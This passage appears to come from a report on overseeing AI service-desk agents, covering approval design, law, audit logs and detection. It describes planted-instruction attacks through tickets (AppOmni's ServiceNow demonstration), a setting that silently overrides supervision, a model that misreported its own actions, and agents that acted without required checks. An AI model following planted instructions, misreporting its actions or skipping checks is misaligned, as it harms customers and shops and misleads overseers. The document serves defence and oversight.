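Under Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, models must stay within their authorised scope, use only the access a task needs, and stop when their authorisation expires, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule.

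InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes two of Microsoft's planned tests that bear on autonomous action. One checks whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Another checks whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without undoing the finished part unasked. The second test is useful for a service desk, where an agent that discovers it has issued a wrong refund shouldn't charge the customer's card again without asking, because the correction is itself a write action.

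Microsoft hasn't yet trained its models on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft covers only Microsoft's own models (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*), so a company that runs another developer's model on Microsoft's cloud gets no protection from it. Even for a model trained on the final version, that training would be a weaker safeguard than a check outside the model.

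Microsoft's contract terms for its AI services, which are also called a code of conduct, do bind customers. A 2025 version requires customers to have robust access controls and strong user authentication. The usage restrictions expressly cover applications that act autonomously.

| Document | Where it draws the line | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | No one |
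| OWASP's list | Least autonomy; authorisation for high-impact actions | No one, unless a contract adopts it |
| NIST's request | None | No one |
| Microsoft's draft code | Authorised scope and minimum privilege | Microsoft's own models, from 2027 |
| Microsoft's service terms | Access control and authentication | Customers, by contract |

None of these documents gives a figure for the largest refund an agent may issue without approval. That is reasonable, since a sensible limit for a jeweller would be too high for a kettle shop, but it means a company can follow all of the documents and still set its limit badly.

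### When the EU AI Act reaches a service desk

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on oversight and record-keeping apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Issuing refunds and resetting passwords aren't on its list of high-risk uses. An agent doesn't become high-risk just because it can spend money or has too much access.

A desk can come under these rules if its agent takes on other work that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, or making decisions about promotion or dismissal. A bank's agent that explains a charge is not covered, but one that decides who gets a loan is. An internal help desk could be covered if managers began using its agent to evaluate employees' performance. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks in these areas, but not if the system profiles people.

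The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority, but it doesn't have to get a person's approval for every action. The system must also record events automatically, and the company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

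These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses described here, so a company with a high-risk desk has to check which date applies. The kettle shop's refund agent is outside the high-risk rules either way.

A lighter duty does apply to ordinary service desks. Since August 2026, providers of systems that interact with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Disclosure helps customers decide how much to trust an answer, but it doesn't prevent the system from issuing a forbidden refund.

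The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may matter more for many desks. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a refund on a kettle probably doesn't qualify, but closing someone's only bank account might. The regulation also requires appropriate security for personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the French data protection authority has published a note on agents, adding to commentary from its British and Spanish counterparts.

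### Who pays when an agent errs

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot invented a discount rule that another page on the airline's website contradicted.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

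The well-known decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is quite ordinary. The tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as the company's own and asked whether the customer had reasonably relied on it. Someone who deliberately manipulated an agent into promising a refund would have trouble showing that they had reasonably relied on the promise.

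About two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result. A business information service had wrongly reported that a company was due for deletion from the register for lack of assets. The service blamed an automated process, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to use that software. This case is closer to a corrupted ticket than *Moffatt* is, since the harm came from a false entry rather than from advice to a customer.

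A warning to users can sometimes help the defendant. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. The journalist who received the statements had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe what ChatGPT told him. A shop shouldn't expect the same result from a line of small print, because its customers have good reason to believe what its service desk tells them about its own refund policy.

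If an attacker tricks the agent into issuing a refund, the shop normally bears the loss and can try to recover it from the attacker. If the agent gives a stranger access to a customer's account, the customer may have a claim against the shop for poor security. Whether the shop can recover any of these losses from its supplier depends mostly on their contract. IMDA advises companies to settle security, performance and data protection obligations in that contract before deploying an agent.

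The supplier may sometimes be sued directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened applications for many employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed part of their hiring decisions to its software. The ruling weakens the argument that a software supplier can never be liable for decisions its customers delegate to it, but it was preliminary and made under employment law, so it doesn't establish that a help-desk vendor must pay for a wrong refund.

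The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer who missed a refund can't use it. A customer whose personal files were destroyed by an agent might be able to. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves most other claims to national law.

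### Who should choose the defaults

Vendors have an argument for letting the company running a desk choose how much freedom its agent gets, since that company usually bears the losses first. A hospital and a kettle shop face different risks, and each knows its own better than the vendor does. The AI Agent Index notes that whoever designs an agent on ServiceNow's platform sets its execution mode, which determines whether it pauses for approval. Requiring approval for every action by default would also remove most of the benefit of buying an agent.

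Aaron Costello of AppOmni accepts part of this argument. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that he said the only fix for the planted instructions he demonstrated on ServiceNow was to keep a human in the loop, and acknowledged that this would undercut the automation customers want. He still thinks the feature that lets agents recruit one another should be off by default. ServiceNow left it on, but emailed customers about the risk and credited AppOmni with the finding.

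Costello overstates the case for a human in the loop, because putting the two agents in separate teams would also have blocked his demonstration. But this strengthens his argument about defaults. If the feature is off by default, customers can avoid this risk without adding an approval to every action, and only those who need agents to cooperate have to decide how to control them.

Customers are also more likely to notice when a feature they need is off than when one they don't need is on. A company that needs its agents to cooperate will find out within a day that the feature is off, because the work won't get done, but a company that doesn't need it may not find out it is on until someone plants an instruction in a ticket. Vendors know which features let an agent reach more data or act with more authority, so they are in a good position to switch those off by default.

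Opt-in settings also offer only limited protection. If cooperation between agents is the main selling point, most customers will switch it on during setup and forget about it. They also need information to choose well, and the AI Agent Index found no published safety evaluations or independent tests of ServiceNow's agents. An administrator who saw only a switch labelled "enable collaboration" would have little idea what a stranger's ticket could then make the agents do.

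Some products already have cautious defaults that users can change. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact the internet. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. A team working on a low-risk prototype can loosen these settings, but CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a previously approved command later looks suspicious.

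Microsoft has moved in the same direction with Dynamic Permissions, a feature it announced in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes the feature as giving an agent only the authority an approved task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The agent can't gain authority that its user lacks. In *AI agents must be given limited access to network* (Aryan, 2026), Microsoft's Mike Yeh says agents should by default have the least privilege their task needs. Customers can choose to require human approval of higher-impact actions, so each customer still has to decide which actions those are.

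## Approval by a person

The customer in the earlier example, who asks for a refund on day 45 because she was in hospital, wants $240 back for two kettles, and her claim has to go to an employee. The agent can still read the ticket, look up the order and propose the refund. The software then has to hold the proposal, show it to the employee with the grounds for it, record the employee's answer, and block anything the employee did not accept.

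*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how such a pause can work. The system saves the complete tool call and sends it to the approver named in the tool's rules. The agent gets a reference number for the pending request, so it can tell the customer about the wait or work on another ticket. If the approver accepts, the system runs the saved call instead of asking the model to write it again, because the second version might differ from the one she read. If she refuses, the agent receives her reasons and can pass them on.

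### Supervised and autonomous modes

In ServiceNow, a tool in supervised mode waits for a person's approval before it runs, while an autonomous tool runs without approval. According to ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026), an administrator sets the mode for each tool and can use supervised mode for sensitive or critical actions.

An agent can also be one step in a longer automated process. According to ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* (2026), the designer chooses the agent's mode and can name a "support user" to review its work. In the page's example, an agent gathers details of how an incident was resolved. The process pauses until the support user responds in a chat panel, and then emails the result.

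AppOmni recommends supervised mode for every tool that changes records or sends email. In its planted-instruction demonstration, supervised mode would have shown the administrator a request to rewrite a ticket's description when she had asked only for a category. That mismatch is fairly easy to spot, but AppOmni reports no test of how often administrators would do so.

The system property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, which is off by default, can cancel the supervision. ServiceNow (2025) says it runs whole workflows autonomously and overrides any tools set otherwise. AppOmni says, more specifically, that an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously when the property is on. An administrator who checks only the individual tools may then believe that they still wait for approval. The safest check is to trigger a supervised tool in a test system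 and see whether it stops. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk in a different system, where a pause can end in automatic approval if someone has configured it that way.

Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes a supervised mode in which an employee reads the steps its help-desk agent proposes and approves the plan by selecting "Start Plan" before the agent carries it out. In both supervised and autonomous modes, the agent pauses at steps where it has low confidence, which "can include" irreversible ones such as sending an external email.

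An employee can judge a plan more easily than a series of isolated calls, but she approves it before she can see exactly what each call will contain. A misled agent may be quite confident about the wrong step, so code should trigger the pause if a person is meant to see every refund above $200.

### Customer, employee and second employee

The customer's confirmation catches misunderstandings. If the agent proposes to refund both kettles and she meant only one, she can say so before the refund is issued. An honest customer can also refuse a change that a planted instruction has added to her case. But a fraudulent customer will confirm the refund, just as the impostor in the BodySnatcher demonstration could confirm each new record.

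An employee's approval helps protect against false stories, because she gains nothing from the refund and can check the story against the shop's records. It also helps against planted instructions, especially if she started the task herself and knows what she asked for. It does not protect the shop if she is dishonest or someone has stolen her login.

Some requests should need approval from a second employee. The software has to require a different account for the second approval, and it should show the second employee the records before the first employee's decision, because otherwise she may simply agree with her colleague. This doubles the work of review. It is probably worthwhile before the desk gives someone an administrator role, but rarely for a minor request such as a kettle. Even two careful employees will approve the wrong thing if they both rely on the same false record.

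### An approval for one exact action

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes two conditions for an approval. Someone who has taken control of the agent must be unable to produce it, and it must be tied to the exact action that runs. These conditions are modelled on a European rule for remote payments, which requires the code that authorises a payment to be tied to the amount and payee the payer sees. Changing either makes the code invalid.

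This is slightly harder to apply to the kettle shop's narrow refund tool, which accepts only an order number. An approval that covered just the tool's arguments would remain valid even if the refund amount changed. So the software has to calculate the amount before it asks the employee, store it with her approval, and calculate it again just before paying.

Suppose the employee approves a refund of $240 to the original card at 10:00, and the approval lasts until 14:00:

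| What happens next | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent submits the refund at 10:05 and nothing has changed | The shop pays $240 and the approval is used up |
| A correction to the delivery charge raises the amount to $255 | Rejected; the employee must approve the new amount |
| A colleague separately refunds one kettle, leaving $120 | Rejected, although the amount has fallen |
| The payment times out and the agent tries again | Rejected; someone must find out whether the first attempt paid |
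| The fraud team puts a hold on the order | Rejected; the record has changed |
| The agent first submits the refund at 15:00 | Rejected; the approval has expired |

There is reason to reject even the smaller refund, because the employee made her decision without knowing about the other one, and the customer may have asked twice. Kodathala and colleagues allow an approver to leave a detail open within a stated limit, so she could have approved "up to $240". That would save a second review, but the remaining $120 would be paid without her being told why the amount had changed.

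*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a working version of these conditions in an assistant for an electricity grid's control room, where an operator must approve certain simulations and forecasts. Each approval applies to one user, session and tool call, and it expires. The software marks the approval as used in a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts can't both use it.

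An approval should also be required on top of the existing checks, without replacing any of them. In *Agenra* (2026), a call that differs from what the reviewer approved fails immediately, and one that matches must still pass the ordinary policy check. At the shop, the employee's approval therefore takes effect only if the 30-day rule already has an exception for hardship.

Approval is easy to implement incorrectly. LEANGUARD accepts each confirmation only once, but when Sankar and colleagues audited it, they found that it had recorded or matched some confirmations incorrectly. One was missing the customer's payment limit.

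Finally, the approval must be stored where neither customers nor the agent can write. HappyFox, a help-desk product, keeps approvals in a container apart from the rest of the ticket's activity. Even when approvals are separate on the screen, the refund tool itself must check the protected store and ignore anything in the ticket that resembles an approval.

### How closely people look

These conditions establish what the employee approved, but they don't ensure that she read it. Much of the evidence on whether people read what they approve comes from programming, where agents ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop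 paying close attention to what they approve.

Most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is stronger evidence that they pay attention to some kinds of request.

Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

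Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a reason to favor them. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. These limitations cast less doubt on the decline over a session, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. Most of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%.

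For a second group, a model let routine actions through and asked about only ten, including all seven extra ones. This group approved 46.1% of the extra actions, so cutting the number of prompts nearly in half didn't make people stricter. However, the session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask me", and then approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about.

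People can also be confident in an agent's work when they have missed a fault in it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the visible checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

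Participants readily noticed a fault when a failed check revealed it. Noticing one seems to have made them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

Care in one part of the job doesn't guarantee care in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. That may be because heavier users hear about more incidents, but it suggests that warning people about the danger won't be enough.

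Long before language models, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises research in aviation and monitoring, where people overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its bad advice. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable.

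Studies that use paid testers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did work resembling their own. The 13.6% may therefore be a low estimate for people whose job is to review.

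### How far coding resembles a service desk

None of these experiments observed support staff. But a support employee who approves refunds, like a developer who approves commands, sees a long run of similar requests, nearly all of them fine, and gets work done faster by saying yes.

Her job is easier in other ways. She isn't in the middle of her own project, her name is on the decision, and a refund is simpler to understand than a shell command. But she often didn't start the task, so she can't compare the action with her own intentions, and she may have a queue to clear by the end of the day. A hostile customer writes to persuade her as well as the agent, whereas no one argued for the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

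Anthropic found in its study of agent autonomy that new users of its programming agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. An employee has little to watch during a refund, because the agent moves the money with a single tool call.

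The earlier calculation of when a review pays for itself was based on the employee stopping 80% of the bad refunds she sees. If she stopped only 13.6%, the threshold would rise from $1,875 to about $11,000, or from $94 to about $550 if a fifth of all requests were hostile. The kettle shop's actual rate is unknown, but the shop can measure it by mixing a few invented bad requests into the queue, with the payment disabled, and counting how many the employee refuses.

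### What the reviewer should see

What a reviewer sees may differ from what the agent read, as Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) warn in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, published by the bug-bounty company Intigriti. An employee who judges a refund by reading the ticket and the agent's summary therefore has a weak basis for her decision. The remedy is to put facts from the shop's own systems beside the request. For the hardship claim, the screen could look like this:

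| The customer says | The shop's records show |
|---|---|
| The kettles arrived about a month ago | The courier delivered them 45 days ago |
| This is her account | She entered a code from her registered phone at 9:52; her email address hasn't changed in two years |
| She has had no money back | No earlier refund on this order |
| She was in hospital | Nothing |

Above the table, the screen would show the action: a $240 refund to the original card, outside the 30-day limit, with no easy way to get the money back. The empty entry in the last row would show the employee what she has to decide for herself. She might ask for a letter from the hospital or decide that $240 isn't worth the trouble.

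Ordinary code should fill in everything on the card except the customer's words. Kodathala and colleagues propose generating the card from the actual tool call and confining the agent's explanation to a box labelled as untrusted. They tested the idea on 15 language models acting as reviewers. The models caught 30% of the bad requests when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The result shows that the card contains the necessary information, but no people took part in the test, and a tired employee may still not use that information.

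The programming experiment suggests one way to help her. People handle faults much better when they are told about them, so the software should make the comparison itself and highlight the difference between "about a month" and 45 days. It should highlight only differences that could affect the decision, or she will learn to ignore the highlighting.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A button labelled "always approve refunds like this" would therefore be a mistake, because employees are most likely to press it when they are least attentive.

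A full history of the agent's steps is less useful at the top of the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how the presentation of an agent's actions affects how people check them. They concluded that communicating the agent's process is important but has shortcomings. For a refund, the history could go behind a link that the person approving it can open when the records and the request don't agree.

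### Whether approval cancels the savings

Costello's point to AdExchanger that human approval undercuts automation is a good argument against requiring approval for every action. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers who use the Model Context Protocol to keep approvals on, so that end users can confirm every operation, including reads. That may be sensible for a personal assistant, but the end user of a customer-service desk is often the customer, so the advice would produce many confirmations there and no defence against fraud.

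Only a few actions need a person's approval. If the kettle shop gets 1,000 refund requests a week and each review costs $3, reviewing them all costs $3,000. If 3% are late, above the cap or otherwise need judgement, reviewing only those 30 costs $90. That is about six each working day, which leaves the employee time to read them. Having fewer reviews also makes people less likely to turn the approvals off. Anthropic found that 62% of its programming agent's users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

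The reply depends on the product. ServiceNow sets supervision for a whole tool, so a single supervised refund tool would hold all 1,000 requests for approval. The shop would need an unsupervised tool for refunds within the cap and a supervised one for the rest. The reply also assumes that code correctly handles the 970 requests that no one reviews. Fewer prompts won't guarantee that the employee pays attention, as the second group in Yan's experiment showed. A hijacked agent could also send the employee too many requests to review, so the software should limit how many an agent can have waiting.

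A model could do the reviewing more cheaply, and 89% is much better than 13.6%. But in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where its agent had overstepped, the automated check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger and found some sign of the user's consent, but did not establish whether it covered the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The shop could use such a model to stop obviously bad refunds before they reach the employee, but the hospital claim should still go to her.

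## Audit logs and detection

Suppose the employee approves the $240 refund, and two months later an accountant asks why the shop refunded an order 45 days after delivery. The accountant will naturally check the ticket, which the agent can edit. If a mistake or a planted instruction led the agent to write that the customer had proved her identity, the accountant will read that note as fact. The shop needs an audit log, which records who did what, for whom and on what authority, and which the agent cannot alter.

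### One entry

A complete entry for this refund could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and call number | 10:05:07, call 88127 |
| Acting agent | Refund agent, version 14 |
| Acting for | The account holder, who entered a code from her registered phone at 9:52 |
| Prompted by | Message 3 in ticket 5170, with an exact copy |
| Tool and arguments | Refund, order 30416 |
| Policy version | Refund policy 7 |
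| Facts checked | Delivery 45 days ago; no earlier refund; $240 due |
| Decision | Allowed under the hardship exception |
| Approver | Employee 12, at 10:00, for $240 to the original card |
| Result | Processor paid $240, reference 7731 |

The log entry should record the policy version, because the shop may change its deadline next month, and the facts, because the courier may later correct the delivery date. The text that prompted the action is the hardest field to fill in, because any part of the model's context may have influenced the action. When the agent has read several tickets, the entry should list them all.

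Call numbers in an audit log have to be unique so that each action can be matched with its result. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) found that most of the recorded τ-bench conversations they used had repeated call numbers, so their first script matched some completed actions with the wrong results. After they fixed the matching, their count of conversations with more than $100 in charges or refunds rose from 64 to 79.

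The log should also include refused calls. If a customer gets a refund on her fifth attempt, the four earlier refusals are the best evidence that she kept trying until an agent approved it.

### Who writes the log

The software around the model has to write the log, because a model can misreport its own actions, as it did with the invented police calls in the tests by He and colleagues. In Li and Wang's simulated bank, the environment recorded every call with the name of the agent that made it, so no agent could attribute its action to another.

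That bank also shows why handoffs between agents belong in the log. One agent left an important fact out of its summary, which led a second agent to make the wrong decision. A log of only tool calls would have made the second agent appear at fault.

The logging service should accept new entries and offer no way to change old ones. It should record each tool call before the tool runs, then add the result as a second entry with the same call number. If the service is down, actions such as refunds should wait, because otherwise an attacker who can crash the service can act without leaving a record.

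### A chain over three entries

These rules keep the agent out, but whoever administers the log's storage might still be able to edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a one-character change produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

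Here e is the text of an entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts together. For the refund, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters, the chain is:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, employee 12 approves $240 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:05, refund call allowed | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:05, processor paid $240 | b940 | 2fa8 |

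If someone changes "employee 12" to "employee 15" in the first entry, that entry's fingerprint becomes e13d. The second entry still contains the old fingerprint, 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the later fingerprints. The shop should therefore send the latest one, 2fa8, to a place that the log's administrators can't change, perhaps every hour. A rewritten chain would then end in a different value from the copy. The copy also reveals the deletion of the last entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. It can't reveal a change to a new entry made before the next copy is sent.

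A chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a second refund tool bypasses the log, the three entries still fit together, and the shop will find the missing refund only by comparing its log with the payment processor's list. The chain also can't reveal that information was already false when the software recorded it. If a thief typed in the code from the customer's stolen phone, the entry would name the account holder and its fingerprint would be correct.

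### Replaying actions against the rules

With a reliable log, the shop can check every past action against the policy's rules again. Each check must use the records as they were at the time of the action, because a refund that was allowed on Monday may look forbidden after the fraud team puts a hold on the order on Tuesday. Li and Wang's checker does this by starting from a fresh copy of the bank's data and repeating the agent's calls in order.

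Replay finds only violations that the rules can express. A language model can look for others by judging the recorded conversation against the written policy. When Sankar and colleagues tried this on conversations that had run without their monitor, the model flagged 9.7% of them, though some of those flags may have been false alarms.

Replay can also find actions that were correct only by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks to cancel a booking, saying it was made that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The traveller was telling the truth, so the database ends up correct and the agent gets full marks on an ordinary test.

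To find such cases, the IBM researchers ran the policy checks that ToolGuard had generated on each recorded write. When a check needed a fact, such as the booking date, their program searched the earlier tool results for it. If the agent had never retrieved the fact, the program counted a near miss.

Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Among conversations with at least one write action, 8% to 17% ended correctly but contained a near miss, in which the agent acted without making a necessary check. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was available before moving a traveller onto it. GPT-5-chat had the lowest rate of outright policy violations, at 12% of its runs, but the highest rate of near misses, so counting only violations would hide how often it acted without checking.

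The accuracy of the search depended heavily on how the researchers did it. One of them labelled about 400 runs by hand, from two agents, and compared four methods:

| Search method | Correct alarms (Claude Sonnet 4 / Kimi K2.5 runs) | Near misses found (same runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 41% / 35% | 100% / 100% |
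| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the history | 78% / 74% | 78% / 100% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex reads the history | 100% / 100% | 71% / 100% |

The perfect score is limited evidence because each agent had only about 14 real near misses, and the researchers chose the best method using the same runs. The second row is also a reason for caution, since code that another capable model wrote for the same job gave false alarms more than half the time it raised one.

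Kang and colleagues later used a similar measure but counted individual writes. In tasks that a plain agent completed correctly, 25.4% of its airline writes and 47.6% of its retail writes lacked a required lookup. PolicyGuide, which tells the agent its next step, reduced these rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. PolicyGuard, which blocks bad writes, did not reduce the airline rate and barely changed the retail one.

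A near miss at a service desk shows where a lying customer would probably have succeeded. The shop can find these weak points in conversations with honest customers, before anyone exploits them.

### A correct result from a faulty process

A policy can also require steps that don't appear in the final records, such as telling a customer about her rights. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, scores the result and the process separately. In one of its examples, two agents file identical bank disputes, but only one tells the customer that she must also confirm the dispute in writing and where to send the confirmation.

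Seven models each attempted 120 tasks once, with simulated customers. One program checked the result of each task. To assess the process, another program checked things like the order of steps, and a language model judged what the agent had told the customer.

| Domain | Correct result | Correct result and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
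| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecoms | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| All | 69.3% | 13.8% |

Four out of five runs that reached the correct result followed a faulty process. In one insurance case, GPT-5.4-mini opened the right review with the customer's confirmation but never checked whether the person reporting the claim was authorized to do so. On a real service desk, skipping that check could let an impostor through.

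A run fails if it fails any item, even a minor one, and some items come from company workflows rather than the law. For example, 47 of the 466 runs with a correct result but a faulty process broke an insurance workflow rule about which record to read first. A shop that sells kettles would probably score better because it has fewer disclosures to make.

An expert's labels still support the main finding for one model. The expert reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini and found the process sound in only 27, while the judging model passed 33. The judge correctly failed 83 of the 93 runs that the expert failed, and wrongly failed four of the 27 good ones. These runs had been used to refine the judge's instructions, so it may make more errors on new conversations. The expert was a software engineer, and a lawyer might have labeled the runs differently.

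### Checking old conversations against a new rule

Suppose the shop adopts a rule in November and wants to know which conversations since January would have broken it. To avoid rereading every conversation for each new rule, Nagarajan and colleagues had a model summarise each conversation once, without being shown the rules, in a factual account they call a ledger. A second model then checked each rule against the ledger alone.

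Their customer-service tests used 300 recorded τ-bench conversations. The score is the chance that the reader finds a conversation that broke a rule more suspicious than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

| What the model read | One forbidden action | Same rules without tool names | Rules that add up actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.823 |
| Ledger | 0.938 | 0.920 | 0.825 |
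| Extracted list of tool calls | 0.963 | 0.932 | 0.496 |
| Whole conversation, larger model | 0.929 | 0.829 | 0.905 |

Checking seven rules took about 13,700 tokens per conversation with the ledger, 29,700 by rereading, and 3,100 with a list of tool calls produced by a simple script. The list also had an advantage in accuracy because it included the details of each call, while the text used by the other two methods left out the calls in half of the conversations.

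The list failed on rules such as "no more than $100 in total", but a shop can check those without a language model, just as the researchers' scripts worked out the correct answers from the tool records. A model is more useful for rules that are hard to write as code, although the ledger did worse than rereading in two other tests that required judging what a message meant.

On a telecoms desk, where customers can change settings on their own phones, ledgers often didn't record who had acted. One rule forbade the agent from switching on roaming. In 14 harmless conversations, the customer had changed the roaming setting but the ledger didn't make this clear. The reader of the ledger wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of them, but in none of the other 247 harmless conversations.

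A ledger written by a model can't replace the audit log, because any fact the model left out is missing from every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original conversations. A model that reads logs can also follow an instruction planted in them. The researchers told their model to ignore such instructions, but did not test agents that try to hide evidence.

### Mismatches and bursts

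The simplest check is to compare the tools the agent used with the task it was given. If a supervisor asked for a summary of the open complaints and the log shows a refund, someone should review the run. The same check would have flagged AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration, where a request for a ticket's category led to an edit of the ticket's description. For this check, the log must include the original request in the requester's words. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes a more general tool, AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks its recorded runs against them.

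Other attacks show up only across many log entries. Email address changes and password resets are each ordinary, but a stranger would take over an account by changing its email address and soon afterwards resetting its password. Suppose the shop normally averages two such pairs a day, occurring independently. An alarm set to go off at five pairs in a day would do so by chance about every 19 days, and one set at eight about every two and a half years. Real customer activity varies more than this, so both alarms would go off more often. A thief who took over only one account a day would usually stay below either threshold.

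### Six weeks at Instagram

The Instagram takeovers went on for 44 days before Meta discovered them. By Meta's count, strangers took over at most 20,225 accounts, an average of no more than about 460 a day. The daily numbers aren't public and may have been much lower at first. What Meta logged and which alarms it had aren't public either. Engadget reports that security researchers were posting about the flaw on X the weekend Meta discovered it, so the warning may have come from outside the company.

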